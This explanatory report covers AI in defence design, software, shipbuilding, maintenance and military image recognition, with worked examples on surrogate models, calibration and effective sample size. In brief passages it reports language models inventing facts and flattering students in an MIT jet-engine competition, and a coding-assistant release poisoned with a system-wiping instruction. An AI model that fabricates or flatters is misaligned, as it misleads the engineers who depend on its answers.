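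If the simulation gives the uncertain design a drag of 94, that becomes the new record, and the safe design's expected improvement falls so close to zero that there is no need to simulate it. If the result is 103, the record stays at 100, one simulation has brought no improvement, and the safe design is simulated next. An engineer who has only one simulation left and needs some improvement, however small, may reasonably prefer the safe design.

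The rule works only if the surrogate is well calibrated. If the uncertainty of the 98-unit design were really 6 instead of 1, its expected improvement would be 3.5, and engineers should have simulated it first. An overconfident surrogate therefore leads engineers to skip designs worth simulating.

### How an optimiser exploits a surrogate's errors

Suppose an optimiser compares 1,000 candidates that all have a true drag of 100, and the surrogate's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 units. The optimiser picks the candidate with the lowest predicted drag, which will be about 90, so the engineers see a 10 percent improvement that doesn't exist. A longer search makes this worse. Among a million such candidates, the lowest prediction will be about 85.

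Surrogate models are least accurate for the kinds of designs that were rare in their training data. An optimiser tends to arrive at such designs because its search moves towards thinner wings and sharper tails than anyone has simulated.

Engineers can catch this kind of error by running the slow simulation on the winning design. If the simulation gives a drag of 100 instead of the predicted 90, they add the result to the training data and search again. After enough rounds, few such errors remain for the optimiser to find. Engineers can also restrict the search to designs similar to those they have simulated, or penalise designs whose predictions are uncertain, but they may then miss an unusual design that really is better. Designs with highly uncertain predictions are worth simulating, but engineers should not build them on the strength of the prediction alone.

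The slow simulation also has errors, which more simulation cannot reveal, so engineers still depend on wind tunnels and test flights to check its results. DARPA (2026) describes models used in aeronautical design as often inaccurate and hard to apply beyond the conditions they fit. Its AutoDIDACTS programme, which opened for proposals in April, is meant to collect precise measurements from tabletop turbulence experiments and use them to derive better models for aircraft ranging from tiny drones to hypersonic vehicles.

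Design teams often call their shared computer model a digital twin. Saab uses the term for its model of the Gripen E fighter. Engineers from all disciplines work on this model together, and it replaces paper drawings in production. Giberna, Voos and colleagues (2025), in *On Digital Twins in Defence*, define a digital twin more narrowly, as a model that exchanges data automatically, in both directions, with a physical machine. If data flow automatically only from the machine to the model, they call it a digital shadow, and if people transfer the data by hand, a digital model. Under this definition, an unbuilt aircraft cannot have a digital twin. The narrower definition is useful in practice because it separates models that take in measurements from a machine in service from models of unbuilt aircraft, which may rest on simulation alone.

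### What recent projects built and measured

Saab's experimental unit has produced a fuselage for Ruby, an uncrewed aircraft that it planned to fly in 2026, according to FlightGlobal's *Saab innovation unit details 2026 flight-test plan for Ruby vehicle*. The fuselage is more than 5 metres long and consists of 26 printed metal parts. Optimisation and AI algorithms shaped the parts to follow the loads, in forms that Axel Bååthe, who heads the unit, thinks no person could draw. The American firm Divergent Technologies printed the parts and assembled them with general-purpose robots, without special moulds or jigs. The fuselage has passed its structural load test. Saab gives no measurement of time saved, but Bååthe explains that the company expects to save time on adapting the production line, which has always delayed improvements that a good simulation identifies quickly.

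Divergent also designed and printed the airframe of Venom, a demonstrator for an uncrewed strike aircraft, while the startup Mach Industries handled the overall system. The companies say they went from initial design to a flight-ready aircraft in 71 days, according to Army Recognition's *US tests Venom autonomous strike aircraft after 71-day development cycle*. Mach did not explain how it had worked so fast when it published a video of the aircraft's flight, Reim notes in *Divergent Eyes 3D Printing And Robotic Assembly Of Up To 10,000 Units*.

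The third project comes from the US nuclear weapons laboratories. They designed, built and tested a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide between October 2025 and March 2026, then dropped it from an aircraft at 32,000 feet in two flight tests in May, according to Aerospace Testing International. Their parent agency says it cost one-fifteenth as much as a conventionally built system and took one-seventh as long to develop, as 3D Printing Industry's *NNSA Unveils Aires Tide, Its First AI-Designed Flight Vehicle* reports. If the work took about six months, the conventional system would have taken about three and a half years. How much of an improvement this is depends on which conventional system the agency used for comparison.

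All three teams changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the saving came from AI. Printing saves a lot of time by itself. The U.S. Army's *Army Research Laboratory, Soldiers collaborate to experiment with 3D-printed drone* describes a two-pound drone that can be assembled without special tools and whose entire airframe can be printed overnight. The three teams' machines are also demonstrators or test vehicles. An aircraft for regular service has to keep flying for years, in bad weather and with ordinary crews, and showing that it can takes much longer than 71 days.

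In spring 2026, 31 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology competed in seven teams to design, build and test a small jet engine in four weeks, with AI as their main source of engineering help. The sponsors included MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. The engines were meant to produce 50 to 100 pounds of thrust and complete five 60-second runs. According to MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?*, language models helped the students learn design software, compare options and find references. But when detailed design began in the second week, the models invented facts, flattered the students and handled physics poorly, which slowed the teams down and made the students lose trust in them.

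Two teams got as far as testing a full engine. Fast and Fractured used AI heavily and had no experience with gas turbines, yet it was the only finalist whose small test combustor lit on the first attempt. Its engine test ended early when the rotor rubbed against the housing and seized. The winners, 811 Crew, knew more about turbines and had resisted using AI. Their engine ran on jet fuel and produced net thrust, though MIT AeroAstro does not report any engine completing all five runs.

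Zolti Spakovszky, one of the professors in charge, concluded that AI can substantially accelerate such work. The competition cannot show by how much, because every team had access to AI and the teams differed in experience. He also concluded that manufacturing set the pace, which has better support, because suppliers delayed Fast and Fractured week after week. If design takes one week of a four-week project and AI halves that time, the project still takes three and a half weeks.

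### What coding agents do

Software does not have to be manufactured, so designing it faster shortens the whole job. A coding agent takes a description in ordinary language, reads the existing code, writes or changes files, runs the program and its tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Like the design optimiser, it works towards the tests it has, so a fault that no test covers can stay in the code.

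*Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI* (Lavelle, 2025) describes an early case. At 9:04 one morning, a crew member of a P-8, the US Navy's submarine-hunting patrol aircraft, asked Lavelle for a tool to plan flight schedules, a job that occupies a couple of officers in a squadron every day. By 12:40 Lavelle had sent back a working application of more than 5,000 lines, all written by AI. A basic version of such a tool had usually taken him a couple of weeks. He used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have long since overtaken.

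Checking the code now takes much of the time that writing it used to. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour would need almost 17 hours to check an application that Lavelle produced in about three and a half. At the Navy's Dahlgren weapons centre, developers reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. That rate suggests they take reviewing seriously, but it doesn't measure how many faults remain in the code they accept. Kurt Jarvis, who leads technology for an Air Force software directorate, told the same conference that his teams had kept their quality checks unchanged but ran them more often.

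### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code

The US Department of War (the Defense Department) sets out its current rules for AI-generated code in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction on how it builds, buys and manages software. The rules took effect on 8 September 2026. They class AI-generated code as "unverified input" and make developers fully accountable for how they use it. The code must go through the same review and security testing as human-written code, or a similarly rigorous process. Before anyone adds it to a program, reviewers must check for security holes, safety problems, logical errors, subtle bugs and licence breaches.

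A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to security or safety. For other changes, the instruction calls for review according to risk but sets no minimum for human involvement, so another AI model may check much of this code. AI can find flaws and even prove that a program has certain properties, but a reviewing model similar to the one that wrote the code may overlook the same mistakes.

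Developers may not enter non-public code, configuration files or documents into a generative AI tool unless the tool is approved and runs on the department's own systems. The supplier must guarantee by contract that it won't share the department's data and prompts or train outside models on them. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, attributes these rules to officials' fear of leaks through commercial tools. Dahlgren avoids such leaks by running an OpenAI service inside its own network. Code must also meet the requirements of the network that will run it, even if the team wrote it on a less sensitive one, according to Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, part of the department's guidance for developers.

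Teams must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test software. If a model later turns out to produce a particular security flaw, the department can look up which programs might contain it. Attackers also target the coding tools. In July 2025 an attacker inserted an instruction to wipe users' systems into an official release of a coding assistant with more than 964,000 installations, and only a mistake in the attacker's code prevented damage, according to an article in War on the Rocks. A record of models and versions would help to trace such an attack but would not stop it.

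The instruction requires measurable performance benchmarks for software that itself contains AI, and teams must check these before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. This goes further than Hegseth's January strategy, which named no error rate, but each part of the department still sets the benchmarks for its own uses. Software funded from the department's research and prototype budgets is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use, and any office can apply for an exception. These rules leave much to the reviewers, and Code.mil warns that generative AI turns developers from creators into reviewers and introduces new kinds of error.

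### Why staff build what they once bought

Lavelle estimated that buying his scheduling tool through the acquisition system would have cost millions and taken several years. Commanders facing that choice had assigned more officers to the work instead. When a tool takes a morning to build, a squadron can build one for a problem that would never have justified a contract, and change it the next day.

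In *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved*, Green (2026) draws on an Army pilot he took part in to argue that the department should buy computing, agents and access to models, and then write nearly all its own software. It would own the code outright and so avoid the licence fees and disputes over data rights that come with commercial products. Over two weekends, Green built a system that lets AI agents search about 60,000 pages of procurement law and policy. It took 9,500 lines of new code, less than 20 hours of his attention and about $1,700 in model fees. He estimates that a contractor's team of four would have needed 12 to 13 months and charged between $840,000 and $1.2 million.

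His comparison probably overstates the saving. He used a standard cost model that estimates labour mainly from the number of lines of code, so a long program appears to save more than a short one that does the same job. The $1,700 also excludes his own time and the secure development environment that the Army provided. At 300 lines an hour, reading the code would have taken 32 hours, more than he spent on the whole project, so he could not have read all of it at that pace. Such limited review may be acceptable for a prototype that looks up regulations, but it would be reckless for software that steers an aircraft.

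The September instruction also sets a different order of preference, under which staff should look for something the government already owns, a commercial product or free open-source code before developing new software. They must normally share what they write with the rest of the department, so that 20 squadrons don't each maintain their own scheduler. Reusing software makes sense for common needs, but searching for it can take longer than writing a small tool, and officers in a hurry will be tempted to skip the search.

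Somebody also has to maintain the tool when its author moves to another post. Green had his agents document the project in plain English, then handed it to a teammate who had not helped build it and who works on it with his own agents. One successful handover is encouraging, but a failure during an operation would be a harder test if nobody in the unit had ever read the code.

Lavelle suggests a more modest use that would also help buyers. He imagines an aircraft programme with a maintenance backlog, where a small team builds three prototypes in 72 hours and lets mechanics try them for two weeks. The manager might then drop one, expand another in-house and hand the third to industry for refinement. GAO found that agencies struggle to define requirements for AI before they buy it, and a contracting officer can base those requirements on a prototype that mechanics have already used.

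## Manufacturing and maintenance with AI

Late parts can hold up a good design, as they did for the student jet-engine teams at MIT and do for nuclear submarines. The US Navy wants two new Virginia-class attack submarines a year. *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (Oakley, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that shipbuilders were working at half that rate in June 2025 and that the two boats the Navy received that year were both more than three years late. The Navy and its suppliers hope to reduce such delays by using AI to inspect parts, adjust machines, plan work and find missing components. Armed forces also use AI to predict which parts of in-service equipment will fail.

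### Inspecting parts and welds

An inspection model takes a photograph, X-ray or ultrasound scan of a weld and outputs a label such as "crack", a location and a score. An inspector then passes the weld, rejects it or orders another scan. When the model fails, it typically misses a kind of defect that was rare in its training data, and a missed defect in a submarine's hull can kill the crew.

A shipyard that builds one or two boats a year and welds them well has few bad welds for training an AI model to find cracks, and too few to show that the model works. If the yard has records of 30 cracks and the model finds every one, its true miss rate could still be almost 10 percent, because a model that misses 9.5 percent of cracks has a 1-in-20 chance of finding 30 in a row. The yard would need to test the model on about 300 cracks, without a miss, to show with the same confidence that it misses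 fewer than 1 percent. Engineers can create more examples by welding test pieces with deliberate flaws, but these may look different from cracks that form by accident.

### Adjusting a process

In metal printing, a laser melts powder into a solid part, one thin layer at a time. A controller uses camera images and temperature readings of the molten metal to make small changes to the laser's power or speed. It fails when those measurements are wrong. For example, if soot on a viewing window makes the metal look cooler than it is, the controller raises the power and overheats the part, while the displayed temperature stays on target. Other processes can use similar control. GrayMatter Robotics, which specialises in AI for physical work, has used a robot to grind a bulkhead for a ship that HII is building, according to Burgess (2026) in *GrayMatter Develops Advanced Robotics for Future-Proof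 Shipbuilding*.

Military quality rules limit how freely an AI controller may adjust a manufacturing process. In November 2026 Fairbanks Morse Defense announced that it had shipped the first 3D-printed part to meet the requirements of SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for preventing flooding in submarines, and of Level I, its strictest standard for materials. The part is a two-inch copper-nickel pipe fitting that foundries traditionally cast. The evidence for it included an underwater explosion test on a separate printed copy, according to MarineLink's *FMD Ships First-Ever 3D-Printed SUBSAFE Level 1 Component* (2026). Such a test supports the part that goes to sea only if the same process made both copies. An AI controller that changes the settings on every print weakens that assumption. Engineers can qualify a range of settings in advance and keep the controller inside it, but they then give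 up any improvement outside that range.

### Old drawings and closed records

Much military equipment is also older than the digital records that AI needs. In fiscal year 2025, 20 of the Navy's 44 main attack submarines belonged to the Los Angeles class, which engineers designed on paper around 1970. A scanned drawing may not show a pipe that a shipyard moved during an overhaul in the 1990s. If planning software relies on that drawing, it orders a replacement pipe that does not fit.

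Secrecy divides the remaining data among firms. Two rivals may have the same trouble with the same kind of valve casting, but neither wants the other to see its defect records, and classification rules may forbid sharing the drawings. Each firm therefore trains a model on its own small data set. An arrangement like Ukraine's Avengers Labs, where partners train models without direct access to the images, might help. Whenever a firm changes its process, some of its old records also become a poor guide to the parts it makes now.

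### Scheduling a shipyard and tracing its suppliers

A scheduling program uses the tasks, their expected durations and required order, and the available workers, docks and parts to plan who does what and when. The plan is reliable only if the dates it uses are accurate. If a valve due in March arrives in May, the program may have assigned welders to close a compartment that must stay open for it.

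A supplier-tracing program collects parts lists, orders and stock records from many firms. It flags problems, such as a late casting that will delay a particular boat, and lists other firms that could make the part. It goes wrong when two firms list the same valve under different numbers, when a supplier's own suppliers are unknown, or when it recommends a firm that the Navy has not qualified.

The Navy's largest project of this kind is the Shipbuilding Operating System, or ShipOS, for which it announced a $448 million contract with Palantir in December 2025. ShipOS combines data from firms' business software, old databases and daily operations to find bottlenecks. In pilot projects, the time needed to plan a submarine schedule fell from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes at the builder General Dynamics Electric Boat, and material reviews at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard fell from weeks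 to under an hour. The Navy, which is the customer, reported these figures in its press release for the contract, *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025).

The planning hours saved are a tiny part of the work of building a submarine. A basic Virginia-class submarine takes about 13 million hours to build, according to Defense One's *Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production* (2026). Even if planners had been doing the 160-hour job every week, a year's saving would be about 8,300 hours, or less than 0.1 percent of the hours needed for one boat. ShipOS can matter much more if quick replanning lets a foreman move a crew to other work on the morning a part fails to arrive, but the pilot figures do not measure that benefit.

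The contract uses a better measure, since Palantir's payments depend heavily on results, such as getting a particular valve delivered in 10 months instead of 12, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025). After two years, the Navy wants the shipbuilders and suppliers to pay for the software, and firms that see no benefit will presumably stop using it. But a valve may also arrive sooner for other reasons, such as the Navy buying its maker a new machine. The Defense Department has put more than $10 billion into the submarine industry since fiscal year 2018, and Oakley found its progress towards construction goals hard to measure.

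The first rollout of ShipOS connects more than 100 suppliers, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI*. One of them, the metal fabricator Keel, is linking its business system to Palantir's. The submarine programmes have about 27,000 suppliers, so ShipOS will at first connect directly to less than half a percent of them, though presumably the more important ones.

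How much tracing can help depends on why a part is late. *Hadrian Buys Kutztown Foundry, Plans $300M Expansion* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that a Navy programme found in August 2026 that qualified capacity already exists in many of the markets it examined. Software can help buyers find the firms that have this capacity. But the chief executive of the manufacturer Hadrian says only four or five small businesses can make large naval castings, and all of them are overloaded. Hadrian had just bought one of these foundries, so it has an interest in the claim. If the claim is right, the Navy needs more foundries, and a better search won't help much.

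### Whether submarines return sooner

In November 2026 Vice Adm. Rob Gaucher, who manages the Pentagon's submarine programmes, reported that maintenance delays had fallen by more than 40 percent. News outlets disagree about the underlying numbers. *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* (Gossrow, 2026) gives 800 days of delay in fiscal year 2025 and 500 so far in 2026, a fall of 38 percent. *Navy Says Submarine Maintenance Delays Fell Over 40% in FY26* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites Breaking Defense's figures of about 1,400 days falling to 780, with 500 forecast for 2027. The drop to 780 is a fall of 44 percent, which fits Gaucher's statement better. Gaucher attributed much of the improvement to several years of investment in spare parts for the Virginia class, so it is weak evidence that ShipOS reduced delays.

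From fiscal year 2016 to 2025, the Navy's public shipyards finished only about 11 percent of attack submarines' major maintenance periods on time, according to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2026). The average period grew from 744 days in the first half of that decade to 809 in the second. These data end before the Navy announced ShipOS, so they provide a baseline. Comparing them with the same measures in 2028 could show whether ShipOS works.

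GAO also estimates that a delayed Virginia-class submarine costs about $237,000 a day in crew and support. At that rate, ShipOS would have to prevent about 1,900 days of maintenance delay to recover $448 million. That is more than half of the 3,454 days the Navy lost to late maintenance on attack submarines in the five years to 2025, so the target is demanding but not unrealistic. Savings from faster construction, the programme's main aim, would reduce the number of days needed.

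### Two new factories

Hadrian opened its Factory 4 in Cherokee, Alabama, in March 2026 to make submarine parts. The Navy put in $900 million and private investors $1.5 billion, according to the U.S. Navy's *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026). Hadrian plans to have robots weld, machine, assemble, inspect and test parts under the control of its own AI software, Opus. Defense One reports that the company wants to automate 80 percent of the work, train new staff in as little as 30 days and make the factory five to ten times as productive.

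These are all Hadrian's own goals, and the company expected to take two years to reach full capacity. The upper end of its productivity goal is also hard to reconcile with its automation goal. Automating 80 percent of the work raises output per worker fivefold at most, and only if the robots need no attention. To reach tenfold, Hadrian would also have to halve the remaining work.

Anduril chose to use few robots at Arsenal-1, the Ohio factory that builds its Fury combat drone. John Malone, who heads production there, previously worked at Tesla, where he saw an attempt to automate everything endanger the start of Model 3 production. Anduril prefers to have people build the first aircraft and then decide which steps to automate, according to Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026). Its technicians have already gone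 through three versions of the cart that carries the aircraft. The company is also dropping an adhesive that workers had trouble applying, which would have made an AI model trained to inspect those glued joints useless.

Hadrian may have better reasons to automate early, since it makes parts for submarines whose designs are largely settled, while the Fury is new. Anduril says its line has the capacity to produce 150 aircraft a year with three shifts, but it would not disclose its initial pace. With one shift, an aircraft spends five days at each of 22 stations, so a full line would finish one every five days, or about 50 in a year of 250 working days. Three shifts would triple that to about 150, which matches Anduril's figure. When the first Fury was finished in July 2026, the main hangar was still incomplete and a second building was an empty shell, according to WYSU's *Anduril celebrates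 first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026).

Anduril also has a $2.9 billion Navy contract for a yard in Maryland that is due to start making submarine components in 2030. The Maritime Executive's *Anduril and US Navy Invest $6.6B for New Submarine Manufacturing Yard* describes a single system there that will link fabrication, the movement of materials and inspection records. If the system works, engineers could trace a bad weld to the machine settings and batch of steel used to make it, and collect the defect records that inspection models lack.

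### Predicting failures

Armed forces have traditionally replaced parts on a fixed schedule or after they break. Predictive maintenance means replacing them when measurements suggest that they are about to fail. The US Army began fitting its Apache helicopters with sensors for this purpose in 2005. By late 2022, all its Apaches and Black Hawks and 65 percent of its Chinooks had them, according to Airforce Technology, which cites the US Government Accountability Office.

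Sensors in a helicopter's gearbox, for example, record vibration and temperature on every flight. Software extracts a few quantities from these recordings, such as the strength of the vibration at the frequency at which two gears' teeth mesh. A model trained on data from earlier gearboxes, some of which failed, uses these quantities and the hours flown to estimate the probability that the gearbox will fail before the next inspection. If the probability is above a set threshold, the maintenance system issues a repair order, which reserves a part, a mechanic and a place in the hangar.

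A digital twin can make the measurements easier to interpret. A gearbox temperature that may be normal after a steep climb in the desert is a warning sign on a cold, level flight. The twin calculates how hot a healthy gearbox would be under the actual load and weather, and engineers look for a growing gap between that temperature and the measured one. The twin needs a steady supply of data, but Giberna and colleagues note that units may deliberately limit their connections to stay hidden, and that simulation then has to fill the gaps. Meanwhile, the estimate can drift from the machine's actual condition.

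Running the software on board reduces this problem. Fathom5 has put maintenance AI on a US warship and is combining it with a platform from the firm Air, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Air, Fathom Seek to Transform Navy Maintenance Capabilities*. Air's platform forecasts demand for parts and lets sailors complete work orders offline. This account comes from the sellers, who promise shorter repair times but do not yet report any.

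### When to replace a part

The threshold for replacing a part early is the cost of early replacement divided by the cost of an unexpected failure. For example, if replacing a fuel pump early costs $10,000 and an unexpected failure costs $100,000, leaving the pump in place costs *p* × $100,000 on average, where *p* is its probability of failing before the next inspection. Early replacement is therefore cheaper when *p* is above 10 percent.

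This rule treats the $10,000 as wasted if the pump would have survived. When a worn pump will need replacing soon anyway, waiting saves less than $10,000, so the threshold should be lower. It should also be far lower for a part whose failure can bring down the aircraft. If a failure costs 1,000 times as much as a replacement, the threshold is 0.1 percent, and few models can estimate such small probabilities reliably. Crews then have good reason to keep replacing the part on a fixed schedule.

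The rule requires well-calibrated probabilities. The table shows two groups of 100 pumps for which the model's probabilities are wrong. It assumes that a planned replacement grounds an aircraft for one day and an unexpected failure grounds it for 20 days.

| Predicted chance of failure | True chance | Decision under the rule | Cost | Cost of the right decision | Aircraft-days lost | Aircraft-days lost with the right decision |
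|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | Leave in place | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | 400 | 100 |
| 15% | 4% | Replace | $1.0 million | $0.4 million | 100 | 80 |

Overestimating the risk of failure harms readiness when spares run out, though it seems to do little harm otherwise. If a model flags 100 aircraft for new pumps, but the depot has only 40 and needs 30 days to get more, grounding the other 60 aircraft until then would lose 1,800 aircraft-days to prevent two or three failures. A sensible commander would keep most of them flying, and the crews would soon learn to ignore the model.

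A model can also rank the pumps correctly by risk and still lead to bad decisions. If it always predicts half the true probability of failure, mechanics who replace pumps when the predicted risk passes 10 percent will act only when the true risk has passed 20 percent.

The calibration of a model that predicts pump failures is hard to check, because a pump that mechanics remove early cannot fail in service. If failures then fall, the early removals may have prevented them, or the removed pumps may have been fine. To find out, mechanics have to take the removed pumps apart and record how worn they are, which leaves less time for repairs.

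### What the auditors found

The Pentagon told the services to start using predictive maintenance in 2002 and again in 2007. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) reports that they had pilot programmes on some weapon systems but still did not regularly replace parts based on predictive forecasts. Officials cited successes, including possible accidents avoided on the Apache and the F/A-18 fighter, but acknowledged that these came from limited experience and that the services generally lacked metrics for judging the results. The department was spending about $90 billion a year on maintenance at the time.

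GAO made 16 recommendations, and by January 2026 it had closed nine as implemented. Each service now has an office in charge, and all but the Marine Corps have an implementation plan. Six of the seven open recommendations are for the Army, the Marine Corps and the Air Force to set measurable goals and monitor results. The Army thought it might develop its metrics in 2027. The Air Force had promised its own by December 2025 but had not sent GAO an update.

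Only the Navy has done both for its own ships and aircraft. It tracks the average time between failures and the hours of scheduled and unscheduled maintenance per flight hour, and it has required annual reports since April 2025. Unscheduled hours should fall if the predictions are good. Scheduled hours show whether the Navy is achieving that fall by replacing too many parts early.

The Pentagon has built an AI tool called Monument to identify the parts most responsible for keeping weapons out of action. Patrick Kelleher, the official in charge of materiel readiness, wants to tell budget planners that investing in five particular parts will raise readiness by a given percentage, according to *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026). Such forecasts will be hard to check in services that do not measure the results of their maintenance tools. Kelleher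 also warned that the department has too few skilled workers to carry out the repairs it has already planned. This shortage could keep aircraft out of action even when the forecasts are correct.

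## Training on few and unrepresentative examples

A shipyard that welds well produces few cracked welds for training a model to detect them, and an army similarly has few images of enemy equipment. Its drones and satellites record constantly, but they mostly capture fields, roads and ordinary traffic. A mobile missile launcher may be visible for a few minutes a month, and the newest type may not appear until a war begins.

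Somebody also has to label the images, which takes experts when the images are hard to read. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite receives into a picture. It works at night and through cloud, but the picture is grainy, and a vehicle looks different from each angle. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 194,324 radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Eight people spent six months collecting the images, and 14 labellers and two inspectors then worked on them for about four months. If they worked full time, each image took about three minutes of work. The project had placed the vehicles itself, so they could check labels against its records, an advantage that an army at war lacks.

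Developers cannot get much of the existing data because it is secret. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026), which rates 116 models for radar images, attributes the shortage of open labelled data to release restrictions and the need for specialists. Old labels also become less useful as the enemy changes its vehicles, so an archive can grow every year and still contain few images of the vehicles the enemy uses now.

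### Why 10,000 frames can be worth 40

Suppose a drone unit has 10,000 labelled frames from 20 flights, 500 from each. Frames from one flight show the same vehicles in the same light through the same camera, so the 500th adds little to the first. Statisticians measure this likeness with a within-flight correlation ρ. It is 0 if frames from one flight are no more alike than frames from different flights, and 1 if they are identical. With *n* frames in total and *m* per flight, the effective sample size is

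*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 499 × 0.5 = 250.5, and the 10,000 frames are worth about 40 independent ones.

Recording more frames on the same flights would not help, because even with 5,000 frames per flight the effective sample size is still 40. Labelling ten frames from each of the 20 flights gives 36, and labelling ten from each of 40 flights gives 73. The unit should therefore spend its money on more flights, in different weather and places. The formula is exact for an average, such as a measured detection rate, but only a rough guide for training, because frames that share the same weather may still show a truck from many angles.

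Public datasets vary widely in how many independent frames they contain. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) compares collections of thermal images of drones. One has 36,600 frames from eight recordings, which at the same correlation are equivalent to about 16 independent frames. Another has 40,650 frames in 1,760 sequences, equivalent to about 3,400, although some datasets cut long recordings into clips that are not independent of each other. Some frames are exact copies. Export rules limit many thermal cameras to less than 9 frames a second, and recorders that store 25 a second fill the gaps with duplicates. At 9 original frames a second, almost two-thirds of the stored frames are copies.

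A large dataset can also contain too few images of the vehicles that matter. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (Hirsch, Hopgood and colleagues, 2026) used 455,635 radar images of vehicles in Dayton, Ohio, of which 364,291 show sedans and 353 show semi-trailer trucks. The radar took about two images a second, so all 353 could show a single truck that was in view for three minutes.

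### Pretraining on civilian data

Engineers usually take a model that has already learned general visual features from a huge, mostly unlabelled collection of civilian images and adapt it with the few military examples they have. This works less well when the military images look unlike the civilian ones. Models pretrained on ground-level photographs learn to recognise cars by their wheels and buildings by their façades, which are not visible from directly above. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) reports an F1 score (a combination of precision and detection rate) of 0.53 on clean overhead images and 0.12 on images with dense clusters of objects. Rewording the descriptions of the objects did not close the gap and often made the results worse.

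Radar images differ even more from photographs. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), a study from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested models on ten radar recognition tasks. The simplest test gave each image the label of the most similar training image, without changing the model. DINOv2, which Meta pretrained on web photographs, averaged 29.5 percent. A newer model almost 80 times its size reached only 34.4 percent. When Inkawhich trained DINOv2 further on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images, its average rose to 61.6 percent.

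Inkawhich then adjusted three versions of DINOv2 with small numbers of labelled images of 40 vehicle types. The table gives their accuracy on new images taken under the same conditions.

| Labelled images per type | Web photographs only | Plus other radar images | Plus unlabelled images from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.8% | 22.1% | 51.7% |
| 50 | 39.7% | 45.5% | 74.3% |
| 100 | 61.5% | 60.5% | 82.7% |
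| 500 | 91.8% | 90.1% | 96.1% |

With only ten labelled images per vehicle type, pretraining on unlabelled images from the same radar and of the same kinds of vehicle more than doubles accuracy. Pretraining on other radar images no longer helps once there are 500 labels per type. Armed forces can benefit by flying their own sensors over an area and training on the recordings before any expert has labelled them.

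### Classifying by distance to class averages

An engineer with only a handful of labelled images per class can avoid retraining the model altogether. The pretrained model turns each image *x* into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*). For each class *k* with *N*ₖ labelled images, the engineer averages these lists:

*c*ₖ = (1/*N*ₖ) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ), summed over the labelled images of class *k*.

A new image goes to the class whose average is nearest, which is the *k* with the smallest distance ‖*f*(*x*) − *c*ₖ‖.

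Suppose each list has only two numbers. Three launcher images lie at (7, 2), (8, 3) and (9, 4), so their average is (8, 3). Three truck images average (3, 3). A new image at (6, 4) is 2.2 away from the launcher average and 3.2 from the truck average, so the program labels it a launcher. Adding a class takes a few images and one more average, so a unit could do it on the day it first photographs a new vehicle.

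The averages are unreliable if the images used to compute them are unrepresentative. If all three launcher images come from one flight, they count as 1.5 independent images under the earlier formula, and their average will partly reflect the lighting that afternoon. An average of front and side views may also resemble neither view.

Hirsch and colleagues instead computed class averages from ordinary aerial photographs, which are easier to read than radar images, and trained a radar model to place each radar image near the average for its class. On a test set with 77 images of each of ten vehicle types, accuracy rose from 29.8 percent with radar alone to 33.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Accuracy reached 52.2 percent when Hirsch and colleagues counted sedans, SUVs, vans and pickups as one class, because the model often confused these light vehicles with one another.

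### Synthetic images and simulation

When real images are scarce, engineers can make artificial ones, which come with perfect labels because the software knows where it put each object. For *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026), Liiv, Soodla and colleagues used an image generator to produce backgrounds that look like thermal pictures, then placed three-dimensional drone models in them and added noise. They made 20,000 such images and tested detectors on 3,000 real ones.

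All but one of the detectors did worse when trained on the synthetic images alone than when trained on 100 real images. The exception was an older detector that had learned almost nothing from the real images. Every detector did better when trained on the synthetic images and then the 100 real ones than when trained on the real ones alone. With both sets, the older detector's score rose from 0.012 to 0.352 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best detector scored 0.713.

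The artificial drones were too uniform. Real drones heat unevenly, and Liiv and colleagues found that the sharpness of their temperature edges varied more than four times as much as on the artificial ones. The software also did not imitate the way real cameras automatically stretch the contrast of each scene.

Simulation goes further by computing the sensor's signal from the physics, such as how radar waves bounce off a tank's hull, but simulated images still differ from real ones. On one of Inkawhich's tasks, models learned ten types of ground vehicle entirely from simulated radar images and then had to recognise them in real images. The best got 89 percent right. The same starting model reached 99.6 percent on a standard test of ten vehicle types after training on real images. DINOv2 without radar pretraining grouped the images by whether they were real or simulated rather than by vehicle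 type. Simulation also requires an accurate model of the vehicle's shape and materials, which is hardest to get for the enemy's newest equipment.

### Choosing what the experts label

When experts have time to label only 500 of 50,000 images, software can choose which ones. The usual method, active learning, runs a preliminary model on all the images and picks those with the least certain predictions, such as a possible vehicle scored at 0.5, or those on which several models disagree. The experts label these images, the engineers retrain the model, and the process repeats. The software should also choose images from many flights, or the experts may label 500 nearly identical frames of one hard-to-classify barn.

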